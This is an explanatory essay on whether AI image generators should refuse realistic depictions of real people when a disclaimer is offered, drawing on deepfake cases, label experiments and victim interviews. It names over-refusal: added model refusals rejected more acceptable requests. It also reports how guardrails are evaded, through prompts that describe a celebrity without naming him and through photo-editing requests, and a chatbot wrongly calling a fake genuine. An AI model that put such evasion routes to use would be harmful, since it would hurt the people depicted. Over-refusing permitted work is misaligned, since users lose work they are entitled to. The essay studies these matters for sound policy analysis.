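# Should AI systems refuse to make realistic depictions of real people, even with a disclaimer?

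## What is being asked, and what could a disclaimer do?

Generative AI systems can produce photographs, videos and sound recordings of real people in events that never took place. A user types a description or uploads a snapshot and soon has the result. The companies that run these systems must decide which of these requests to carry out. Some users offer to include a notice that the result is artificial, which seems to make the decision easier.

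A user might ask an image generator for a photorealistic picture of a named politician under arrest, "clearly marked as AI", when no arrest has happened. The request could be worded the same way whether the user wants a joke, a magazine illustration or a prop for a lesson on misinformation, or plans to cut the mark off and post the picture the week before an election.

In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative site Bellingcat, used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of a fictional arrest of Donald Trump and shared 50 of them on Twitter, BuzzFeed News reported. *Sara Duterte mugshot AI-GENERATED* (2026), a fact-check by VERA Files in the Philippines, covers a fake police photograph of the country's vice president holding a booking placard.

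The best-documented case involves Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader whom US forces seized in Caracas on 3 January 2026. As the news broke, an X user in Spain who goes by Ian Weber asked Nano Banana Pro, an image generator within Google's Gemini, for "Nicolas Maduro detained by American assault forces. Put granular photo" (in Spanish). The generator produced the picture. Weber cropped off the visible Gemini mark and posted the picture within 20 minutes of Trump's announcement of the raid. His account had fewer than 78 followers, but the picture drew millions of views, according to an AFP interview with Weber in the Malay Mail (2026).

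### Whose likeness, and how it gets into the picture

A person's likeness is the set of features by which others can recognise them, mainly face, body and voice. A person is identifiable in a picture if someone who knows them, or knows of them, could tell who it is, even if the prompt didn't name them. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tested fourteen image models with requests for the actor Daniel Craig. One prompt left out his name and described a lean actor with short dark hair, piercing blue eyes and stubble. In 56 attempts, the models refused seven times and produced Craig's likeness 19 times.

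Sometimes even the user does not know that the person depicted is real. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025), prompts for everyday products such as T-shirts produced recognisable images of real people from an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the model had memorised shop photographs with people in them. When the face came out deformed, a tattoo, haircut or pose could still identify the person.

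A realistic depiction is a generated image, video or recording that could pass for a real one of the person shown, so a cartoon of the politician in handcuffs does not qualify. A deepfake is a realistic depiction, made or altered by AI, of something that did not happen. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) apply a similar test under the EU's AI Act. The content must bear an "appreciable" resemblance to its subject and be capable of misleading somebody about its authenticity, even if the maker does not intend to deceive. Whoever uses the AI system must judge the resemblance case by case by comparing distinctive features. The Commission's term also covers invented people who could plausibly exist.

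These definitions depend on how the content looks, so a picture with a mark on it still meets them. If someone crops out the mark, the rest passes for a photograph.

The people exposed depend on how a user puts a real person into a realistic picture. Typing a name works mainly for famous people, because the generator's training data contains many photographs of them. Editing an uploaded photograph works for anyone the user has a photograph of, and the system doesn't need to identify the person. In January 2026 the White House's official account posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney. The arrest was real, but someone had altered the picture to show her in tears. Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) notes that the homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original.

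Safeguards seem to work slightly less well against editing requests than against text-only ones. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on matched harmful requests of many kinds, including forged events. Gemini 2.5 produced harmful output for 44.0% of the text-only requests and 51.6% of the editing requests. For GPT-5, the figures were 26.4% and 29.0%.

The remaining way is registration. A person records their face or voice with the service, which can then depict them at their own request or at the request of people they have allowed. OpenAI's video app Sora had such a feature, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* lists controls on likeness among the protections the company described in March 2026. Registration is the only way that gives the system any evidence that the person agreed to anything, and that agreement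 may not cover every depiction, such as one showing them in handcuffs when they agreed to appear in friends' holiday videos.

### Where a system can refuse

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks that the arrest request would face in ChatGPT. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies before the image generator receives it. A separate AI monitor then examines the text together with any uploaded image and can stop the process. If the generator makes a picture, the monitor checks that too before the user sees it. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes scans of individual frames and audio transcripts.

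The model the user is chatting with can also refuse, if its developer has trained it to. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from a block by the surrounding system, after which the user sees an error message or nothing at all. When they asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 for images, every refusal was a block. A user with an innocent purpose learns little from a block about what was wrong with the request.

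Training a model to refuse requests that break policy also makes it refuse more acceptable ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) compares the image generator's automatic blocks alone with those blocks plus the chat model's own refusals, using a test set built from thousands of attempts to defeat the safeguards. Adding the refusals cut the rate of policy-breaking output from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the rate at which the system turned down acceptable requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. Any rule that depends on a model's judgement about people will involve some trade-off of this kind, though its size will differ from system to system.

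Inspecting the output is useful even after a request has passed, because the request may not indicate that the image will show a real person. While testing DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI found that an early version sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had named. The company added refusals by the chat model, a longer blocklist of names, and a classifier that removed pictures of public figures after generation.

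Companies act against a user's account last, usually after the pictures have been published. Higgins said that Midjourney appeared to have banned him after the Trump images spread. The company also blocked the word "arrested" in prompts, which stops both users who want to fake a news photograph and users who want to illustrate a crime novel.

A system may also return something harmless instead of refusing or complying. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce political images that its own policy forbids, about 90% returned something harmless, 9% were blocked, and 0.35% showed the user a forbidden image. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), which counted images conveying false claims about US midterm candidates rather than policy breaches, reports that OpenAI's new generator made such images in 80% of cases.

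### Five kinds of disclaimer

A disclaimer, in the broad sense, is any statement that a depiction is artificial, and where it appears matters. A user who asks for a picture "clearly marked as AI" may want the system to print a label across it, which the system can do, or may be promising to disclose that it is AI-generated when posting it, which the system cannot check.

| Disclaimer | Who supplies it | Who sees it |
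| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance in the request ("this is parody", "I have permission") | The user | The system, and company staff if they review the request; viewers never do |
| Mark on the image | The generator or the user | Everyone who sees the picture, until someone crops or covers the mark |
| Caption | Whoever posts the picture, or the platform | Readers of that post, but not of copies that leave the caption behind |
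| Provenance metadata (signed information in the file about how it was made and edited) | The generator or editing software | People and platforms with a tool that reads it |
| Invisible watermark (a hidden pattern in the image or sound itself) | The generator | Detection software, and people who think to use it |

Marks and captions are visible labels, the only disclaimers in the table that an ordinary viewer sees without looking for them. An assurance is useful only as evidence for the system about what the user intends or what the person shown has agreed to, and it tells viewers nothing. It is weak evidence, since anyone can type "I have permission".

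Metadata and invisible watermarks mostly serve investigators and platforms. The European Commission does not accept machine-readable marking as disclosure to the public, because people cannot perceive it without special tools. Those tools also cover only some images. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that the public website Google opened in October 2026 to look for SynthID, its invisible watermark, recognises only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Chatbots are often unreliable detectors too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots tested between February and August 2026 could not identify AI-made media, even media they had generated themselves. Gemini made a similar mistake after Novak used it to create a picture of Trump and the Texas politician Ken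 Paxton with Grimace, the McDonald's character. When asked about the picture, Gemini answered that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men.

Weber's picture of Maduro had several of these disclaimers at one time or another. Weber cropped out the visible mark. Two days later, Weber added a kind of caption by replying to the original post to say that the image was made with AI, but almost nobody reacted. The invisible watermark survived the crop, and news agencies used it to expose the fake. But Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found other copies in which Google's image search did not detect the watermark, possibly because people had filtered or re-photographed them. When users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, whether the picture was genuine, it sometimes answered that it was.

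Platform labels were no more dependable in 2023. One post of the Trump pictures, from an account with just over 3,000 followers, carried a fact-checkers' warning. But according to the Press Herald, Facebook left one of the images untouched when a user with three times as many followers presented the arrest as real.

### Four rules for the system

A company could apply any of four rules to the arrest request. Under blanket refusal, the system makes no realistic depiction of any identifiable real person. It would refuse the arrest request, and it would also refuse the politician's own campaign if it asked for a flattering portrait. A system can follow this rule only if it recognises every real person it might depict, and the Craig and T-shirt findings suggest that it will not recognise them all.

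The consent rule lets a system depict a real person only with that person's verified permission. A politician is unlikely to give permission for a picture of themselves in handcuffs. An opt-out allows depictions unless the person objects. OpenAI adopted an opt-out for public figures in 2025 in place of blanket restrictions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

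Under a context rule, the system refuses certain kinds of depiction, such as sexual or fraudulent ones, and allows the rest. The outcome depends on how the list is written. The list Lee and colleagues wrote for their tests bars images of arrests that never happened and of public figures in fabricated situations. It also permits clearly fictional scenes for education, art or entertainment "with obvious disclaimers", so the arrest request fits both entries.

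The label rule allows lawful depictions of real people if they are labelled, so it permits the requested picture wherever the law does. The Commission's guidelines state explicitly that a label does not affect whether content is legal. Labelling a sexualised deepfake, meaning one that shows a real person naked or in a sexual scene without that person's consent, does not make it permissible.

A company could combine these rules, for example by requiring consent for depictions of private people and labels for depictions of politicians. But only the label rule makes a disclaimer sufficient for every lawful depiction, so the case for it depends most on whether disclaimers work.

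### Three harms a disclaimer might prevent

The most obvious purpose of a disclaimer is to prevent false belief. The official account of Portugal's Chega party and the party's founder, André Ventura, both shared a fake picture of Maduro leaving an aircraft. A Polish member of the European Parliament shared it with a comment about how dictators end up, and several online outlets ran it as a real photograph (Euronews, 2026). Maduro really was in custody, so people who believed the picture were wrong only about the photograph. People who believed the Trump pictures in 2023 were also wrong about the event. A label can prevent either mistake if viewers notice, understand and believe it.

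Damage to reputation is harder to classify. It can come from a false belief, as when voters think a candidate has been in jail. But a viewer who knows that an image of a politician in handcuffs is fake might still come away thinking of the politician as the sort of person who gets arrested. Whether people react this way is an empirical question, and the case for the label rule depends heavily on the answer.

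A fabricated picture can also distress the person it shows. Levy Armstrong knew without a label whether she had cried, and anyone else who finds a fabricated picture of themselves also knows it is false. A label can therefore comfort them only if they think it will lead other people who see the picture to know that too. That may help a politician whose main fear is losing votes a good deal, but it is less clear how much it helps someone who minds that the picture exists.

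## Does a label stop viewers from thinking worse of the person shown?

Psychologists knew long before deepfakes that people keep using information they know to be false. In the usual experiment, people read 10 to 15 short statements about an event. An early statement suggests a cause, and a later one retracts it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the classic version by Johnson and Seifert, in which a warehouse burns down and the early statement implies that somebody was careless. Even readers who can recall the correction still use carelessness to explain the fire. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect, and it occurs even when experimenters warn readers about it in advance.

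A label on a deepfake usually reaches viewers before or with the video, whereas the correction in the fire story comes after readers have absorbed the mistake. This timing should help, but how much depends on what viewers would have thought of the person if they had never heard the fabricated words, and few deepfake experiments have measured that.

### The staged confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) measured this in three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They preregistered all three, which means they put their predictions and planned analyses on record before collecting data.

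The first two experiments used a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret, of an invented local official named John Carter admitting in a bar that he took a bribe. An actor played Carter in the genuine version, and the researchers swapped in another actor's face for the deepfake. The control group saw the genuine version with slot machine noise drowning out the incriminating words.

Before the video, some viewers read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic one, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both warnings also explained what a deepfake is. After the video, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for anyone who disregarded the video. Viewers also explained their ratings in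 their own words, and two raters sorted the explanations by whether they referred to the video, the warning, both or neither.

Experiment 1 compared only the control group with people who saw the deepfake after the specific warning. The warned group's average rating was 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. Of the 75 people warned, 40 judged Carter guilty and cited the video, while ten gave the warning as their only reason for clearing him or reserving judgement. The warned group also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

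Experiment 2 added the missing combinations.

| What viewers saw | Number of people | Judged Carter guilty because of the video | Average guilt rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control (confession drowned out) | 48 | 10.4% | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 86.5% | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 40 | 62.5% | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 34 | 47.1% | 0.62 |
| Genuine video, no warning | 39 | 89.7% | 2.18 |
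| Genuine video, generic warning | 39 | 82.1% | 1.49 |
| Genuine video, specific warning | 38 | 65.8% | 1.29 |

About one person in ten found something incriminating even in the control video, so the deepfake's effect is the increase over that share. Without a warning, the deepfake raised the share who judged Carter guilty by 76.1 percentage points over the control group. With the specific warning, the increase was 36.7 points. The specific warning therefore removed about 52% of the deepfake's effect, and the generic warning removed about 32%.

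Warnings look more effective when measured by average ratings. The specific warning shrank the gap between deepfake and control from 2.43 points on the scale to 0.91, a reduction of about 63%, and the generic warning did about as well. The average ratings and the percentages differ partly because a viewer who moves from "definitely" to "maybe" changes the average but not the percentages, which count both answers as guilty.

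Clark and Lewandowsky's Experiment 3 kept the warning but changed almost everything else. In the video, an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, appears to confess to her followers that someone saw her eating meat. The deepfake came from a video generator trained on three minutes of the actress who played her telling an unrelated story. The share of participants who believed the confession because of the video fell from 87.5% without a warning to 56.0% with one. The experiment had no control group that didn't see the confession, so it can't show how much of the 56% was due to the video.

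### People who accepted that the video was fake

Some viewers may have disbelieved the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who had seen a warning and then said the video was a deepfake. In Experiment 1, 53.8% of them still relied on the video to find Carter guilty. The figure was 44.7% in Experiment 2, where the group included people who had read only the generic warning, and 50.0% in Experiment 3. Across the three experiments, this was 64 of 129 people.

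This is the most striking result in the paper, but "accepted" may be too strong. Clark and Lewandowsky merged the answers "maybe", "probably" and "definitely", so the group seems to include people who thought only that the video might be fake. A viewer who thinks there is one chance in five that the warning is mistaken can reasonably suspect Carter more than someone who has heard nothing against him would, because the confession may be real. Some of the influence a video still has after a warning may come from doubt about the warning.

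Among people who took the video for a deepfake after a specific warning, only 42% in Experiment 1, 43% in Experiment 2 and 20% in Experiment 3 mentioned the warning in their written explanations. More mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. Clark and Lewandowsky interpret this as a lack of trust in the warning, and suggest testing whether people would trust it more if it came from the police or an independent fact-checker. The defects came from face-swapping software available in 2022 and 2023 and a video generator from 2024. A current generator would probably produce fewer defects, so viewers would depend more on the label.

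If doubt explains most of the remaining influence, a more trusted label would remove more of it. The theory of continued influence gives less reason for hope, because it holds that a correction leaves a gap in the viewer's understanding of what happened. People find the gap uncomfortable and fill it with whatever information they have, including the claim they have just heard is false. A label that reads only "this is fake" doesn't give them another account of what happened.

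### The witness who never existed

The second account fits well with the design of Spearing, Norgard and colleagues' *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). They recruited 1,250 people in Britain for each of two experiments. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run in which an unidentified driver left a woman with a head injury. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness names the driver as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. The control group saw no video. Because the deepfake damages somebody who never appears in it, the results bear more on reputations generally than on the person shown.

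Half of the clip's viewers saw a warning before it, for at least five seconds, which said that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false". The warning lowered guilt scores by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average), which is not a small effect in this field. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in scores after allowing for the witness's accent, the other factor in the experiment. Warned viewers still rated Whittaker significantly guiltier than people who had never seen the clip did.

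British participants trusted the witness more when the software gave her an Indian accent, the opposite of what Spearing and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the participants noticed more flaws in a synthetic voice with a familiar accent. If so, what viewers notice for themselves again matters as much as a label.

In Experiment 2, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered guilt scores, but the warning then added little, accounting for 1.0% of the variation in scores compared with 6.4% when she was introduced as a doctor. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the effect that the clip had with a credible witness and no warning. Judging from the published test statistics, the warning alone removed about a third of the effect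 when she was introduced as a doctor, which is less than Clark and Lewandowsky's Experiment 2 would suggest.

A platform could hardly use the fraud convictions anyway, because discrediting the person in a deepfake may harm someone for words they never said, as Spearing and colleagues point out. They studied credibility to learn how people process warnings, and do not recommend discrediting people as a remedy.

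### Small groups, invented people and an inviting task

Only 34 people in Clark and Lewandowsky's Experiment 2 saw the deepfake after a specific warning, and 16 of them (47%) judged Carter guilty because of it. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 65%, so the claim that a warning removes "half" of the effect is imprecise. There is much stronger evidence that some effect remains after a warning, because this happened in both of their experiments that had a control group and again in Spearing and colleagues' much larger samples.

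The task itself is a more serious worry. Participants watched a fake video of a fictional character confessing, then had to say whether he was guilty, with almost nothing else to go on. Some might reasonably have treated the exercise as a story in which the man who confesses did it. Others may have ignored the warning because they suspected that the experimenters were tricking them.

Clark and Lewandowsky reply that people routinely judge fictional characters by their deeds, and that few filmgoers would consider a murderer innocent because the film is fiction. None of the participants' written explanations expressed confusion about the layers of fiction or suggested that people were guessing the experiment's purpose. The film comparison is imperfect, because films don't usually open with a notice that one of their scenes never happened even within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky concede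 that they cannot rule out this explanation of their results.

Spearing and colleagues reduced the problem somewhat by asking about other matters, such as how well the police had handled the crash, to make the focus on Whittaker's guilt less obvious. But they also gave participants an unsolved crime and a single suspect.

*Did he or didn't he?*, a paper on how people form impressions of others, reports mixed evidence on whether withdrawn allegations continue to affect what people think of someone. One explanation is that an allegation sticks when it fits the other information people have. For example, a confession to bribery fits a briefing about a local official better than it fits a list of unrelated facts about him. By the same reasoning, a fabricated arrest picture might do more lasting damage to a politician already under investigation than to one who isn't.

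Neither Carter nor Whittaker had an existing reputation. Viewers who know a politician may have good reason to reject an out-of-character statement, and Spearing and colleagues accept that warnings might work better for such people. Experiments with real politicians have tested remedies other than warnings. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes one that Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. American participants saw either a genuine address or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. In the Dutch deepfake, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an anti-immigrant speech.

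Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, but still thought worse of the politicians after watching them. Ratings fell most among the politicians' own supporters and hardly changed among opponents, whose ratings were already very low. Some participants then read a point-by-point fact-check, which made them believe the video even less but did not improve their opinion of the politician. By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded, whether or not participants had read the fact-check.

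Viewers who distrust a deepfake can even wrongly blame the person shown. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) asked 601 people to explain their reactions to political deepfakes. Those who distrusted the plausible one mostly attributed their distrust to the politician's insincerity.

The strongest evidence on the other side is *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial harm to an innocent politician, but the same kind of claim in text alone did not. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it. Perhaps it is easier for a fact-check to settle whether a scandal took place than to remove the bad impression left by watching a familiar politician say something offensive.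 A fact-check also contains far more information than a label, so Dan's result doesn't show that the words "AI-generated" on a picture would do the same.

A better experiment would put an ordinary label on a deepfake of a real person, measure viewers' opinions of that person before and after they watched it, and compare the results with a group that never saw it. It would follow both groups for longer than a week. The experiment would be awkward to run because the debriefing at the end is itself a correction, and these researchers have found corrections inadequate.

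The invented official may be a reasonable stand-in for private individuals, though. A stranger who sees a labelled deepfake of a schoolteacher knows as little about the teacher as the participants knew about John Carter. Unlike a politician, the teacher has no public record that could contradict the deepfake and no loyal voters who would doubt it.

### What labels do to other pictures

Wrongly labeling a real video as fake can help a guilty person. In Clark and Lewandowsky's Experiment 2, falsely flagging the genuine confession as a deepfake cut the share of participants who judged Carter guilty because of the video from 89.7% to 65.8%. The same false flag had little effect on the genuine video in Experiment 3. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" when a person caught on camera can escape some of the consequences by claiming that the footage is fake.

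The generic warning didn't make people any more likely to think that the video was a deepfake, but it still lowered their guilt ratings, for the genuine recording as well as the fake one. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings altogether. If an AI company attached a general notice about deepfakes to its service, it would give viewers a reason to doubt everything without helping them tell what was fake.

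In a two-wave experiment by Hameleers and Marquart, calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility, and the effect was still there three days later. The milder accusation was more believable. People also suspect ordinary news photographs that no one has called fake. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought even the real photograph was AI-generated, and those who did rated the outlet's quality about ten percentage points lower.

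Even accurate labels can mislead. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 social media posts. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half was split between AI-generated and human-made images. A control group saw no labels. The other groups saw "AI-Generated" labels on the AI images, but for one of these groups the researchers deliberately put some labels on the wrong posts.

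Labels had a small effect of the kind legislators hope for. When a false claim came with an AI image, people judged it correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But people in the labelled groups were also less willing to believe true claims that came with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made ones. They treated information about how an image was made as a judgement on whether the post was true. Overall, they became very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. That overall result depends on an artificial mix of posts, and the researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI images. Labels would do better on a feed where nearly every realistic AI image was deceptive.

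Another danger is that people will trust a picture because it has no label. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six, chosen at random. People who had seen a label rated unlabelled images as slightly more credible, by 0.057 standard deviations. This increase was about a fifth the size of the drop in credibility for labelled images. It seems to have been mostly for genuine photographs, where it does no harm. The increase for unlabelled AI images was smaller and could have been due to chance.

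These side effects hardly matter for one deepfake of one person. They matter more for a company whose system makes millions of images, because labels are often missing. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which only a third of the deepfakes that experts had identified carried a platform's label. The labels on some fakes make the unlabelled ones slightly more believable.

### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

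The user in the opening example wants an arrest picture "clearly marked as AI". That label would describe how the picture was made. A label could instead state that the picture is false or may mislead viewers.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans. The experiments used misleading AI images that had circulated outside the study, including images of politicians, celebrities and religious leaders. One was a Midjourney picture from the account of Eliot Higgins, who made the Trump arrest images. Each participant saw a single post, said how likely they were to share or respond to it, did an unrelated task, and then rated whether the post's claim was true.

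In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Of the differences between these labels, only the one between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

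The label's wording mattered most for people's willingness to share the post. "AI-Generated" on its own made no detectable difference in either experiment. In the first experiment, every label that did not mention AI made people less willing to share, though labels had weaker effects on sharing in the second. A person can believe that a picture is fake and still find it funny or politically useful, and a label about how it was made gives them little reason not to share it.

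Pawelczyk and colleagues found no such difference in belief between wordings. "AI-generated" lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations and "Misleading" by 0.28. The smaller text under their "Misleading" label also mentioned AI, so the two labels were less distinct than they sound. The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general signal for caution, whatever its exact words. "AI-generated" may also have become a stronger warning by April 2025, when they ran their study, than it was for Wittenberg's participants in 2023.

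People read more into the label "AI-generated" than it means. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers doubted headlines with that label even when they were true or written by a human, because readers assumed that AI had produced the whole article. This gives honest users a reason to avoid labels. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout, but did not disclose it because the edits seemed minor and viewers might assume the entire post was AI and scroll past. A blunter label would probably protect the person in a deepfake better, but it would also give whoever posts the picture more reason to crop the label out.

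## Does a label spare the person depicted?

How much a label helps the person in a fabricated picture depends on how much of the harm comes from people believing the picture is real. Nearly all the research on this concerns sexualised deepfakes.

In June 2024, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian adults who had experienced sexualized deepfake abuse and ten who had committed it for *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026). Eleven of the victims were women, and eight of the perpetrators were men. The team had already used the same interviews to study motives in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025). Nine victims said that someone had made a sexual image of them, and eight that someone had shared one. Eight had received threats to make an image and seven had received threats to share one, which the researchers also count as abuse.

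### Harm that depends on what others believe

Some victims suffered because people took the image for real. A woman the researchers call Taylor learned that someone had opened an account in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. The account mixed her own photographs with pictures of her face on another woman's naked body. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side job. Ashanti worried about employers' background checks. Kim, who worked with children in a small community, feared someone would report her.

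A label that viewers noticed and trusted would have reduced these fears, although the experiments with staged confessions suggest that it would not have removed them. It might also have weakened some blackmail threats. Four victims said that people they had met online demanded money to keep sexual deepfakes from the victims' friends. A blackmailer has less power if those friends can tell at once that the picture is fake, but the friends would still see a sexual picture of someone they know.

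Other harms would remain even if nobody thought the image was real. Poppy, who learned from a stranger's email that her image was on a website, felt violated and exposed. Kim was embarrassed that her mother had seen the pictures. Victims could not find out who had kept copies, and several changed how they lived as a result. Kim gave up social media, and Paige became suspicious of any partner who wanted a photograph of her.

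Even damage to a person's reputation does not always depend on people believing a depiction is real. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women, not all of them victims, and reported that people blame and shun women even over sexual deepfakes they know are fake. One student had to give up her positions in voluntary organisations after classmates circulated explicit images with her face on them, and her mother told her to leave university. It is unclear whether the people who put pressure on her believed the images. Sultana and colleagues still recommend labels, along with statements from third parties, because these would let a woman contest an image without discussing it publicly herself.

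### Having to prove that an image is false

Most of the harms Flynn and colleagues found also appear in earlier research on people whose real intimate pictures were shared. The main exception is the burden of proving that the image is fake. Stella's abuser sent her sexual images, insisted they showed her and said nobody else would be able to tell. She did not want to explain the images to a male police officer and could not see how the police would prove that the woman in them was someone else.

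A disclaimer could help more with this harm than with any other. Provenance metadata or an invisible watermark would give someone in Stella's position evidence that does not depend on her word, and may be harder for an abuser to notice than a visible label. She would still have to show the image to somebody who could check it. If the check found nothing, a police officer might wrongly conclude that the picture was real.

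### "Clearly done as a joke"

The perpetrators' accounts show how someone can use an image's fakeness as an excuse for making it. Flynn and colleagues interpret these accounts using an old idea from criminology, "techniques of neutralization". People who knowingly break a norm can keep a good opinion of themselves by, for example, denying that anyone was hurt or blaming the victim. One perpetrator, Idris, had made images of a male friend whom others teased for seeming gay. He thought fakes were harmful when someone made them maliciously and tried to pass them off as real, but harmless when they were "clearly done as a joke".

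Another man, Luca, made fake pictures and videos of male friends in sexual acts with other men for their bachelor parties, and had some of the images printed on T-shirts. The joke didn't depend on anyone believing the images were real. Louis's friends admired his deepfakes and asked how he had made them, so they evidently knew without a label that the images were fake.

These stories come from the people who made the images. Flynn and colleagues did not interview the friends on the T-shirts, so we don't know how they felt about the joke. One victim, Emilia, described what happened to her as a joke, but a very stupid one that went too far. The researchers suggest that playing down the abuse may help victims cope with it.

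A label might even help someone who wants to believe that a sexual deepfake hurts nobody, because they could point to the words "AI-generated" as proof that nobody was deceived. This is speculation, since neither paper tests it, but similar reasoning has influenced the law. According to Flynn and colleagues, England and Wales left sexualised deepfakes out of their laws on intimate images until 2023 on the grounds that the images were not real.

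Some excuses did not depend on the images being fake. Deon belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and circulated a woman's OnlyFans pictures without her consent. A few members objected, but most thought the pictures were acceptable to use because she had put them online herself.

### How common the abuse is

Twenty-five interviews can show that a kind of harm occurs and how it comes about, but not how often. Taylor's conversation with her manager, for example, is good evidence that a fake account can affect someone's working life. A recruitment company found the participants among people who had agreed to take part in research, and those worst affected may have stayed away. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not track recovery. They also interviewed no comparison group of victims whose images were genuine, so their conclusion that the burden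 of proof is distinctive relies on a comparison with published research.

Survey estimates of how common the abuse is vary widely. Flynn and colleagues put the range among adults at about 1.8% to 14.1%, but the lower figure looks like a mistake. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, in which 1.8% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share deepfake pornography. The share who reported being victims was 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 2.6%.

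Two American surveys cover younger people, one by the child-safety organisation Thorn and the other by Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Pornographic deepfake videos, made, shared or threatened since the person turned 18 | 2.2% |
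| Earlier survey cited by Flynn and colleagues | 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Any digitally altered nude or sexualised image, made, shared or threatened | Just over 14% |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20 in the US | Sexualised deepfakes | 6% |
| Steel | 557 people aged 13–17 in the US | Naked AI-generated images made without consent | 36.3% |

Much of the gap between the two adult surveys probably comes from what the researchers counted. Umbach and colleagues first asked about digitally altered images, then whether the material was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake, so they didn't count people who appeared only in an altered photograph. In their survey, from mid-2023, only 28.1% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography. Some victims may therefore not have recognised what had happened to them, and others never find out that an image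 exists.

Steel's figure needs more caution than the rest. A survey company invited 9,098 parents, who could read the questions in advance, and only 967 agreed to let their child take part. These families may differ from others in ways that affect the answer. The survey also excluded 264 young people who gave ages outside the range of 13 to 17, although the company had selected them as teenagers, which raises doubts about how reliable the panel was. Steel calls the results a lower bound because the survey did not cover images made by adults, but its recruitment could have pushed the figure up.

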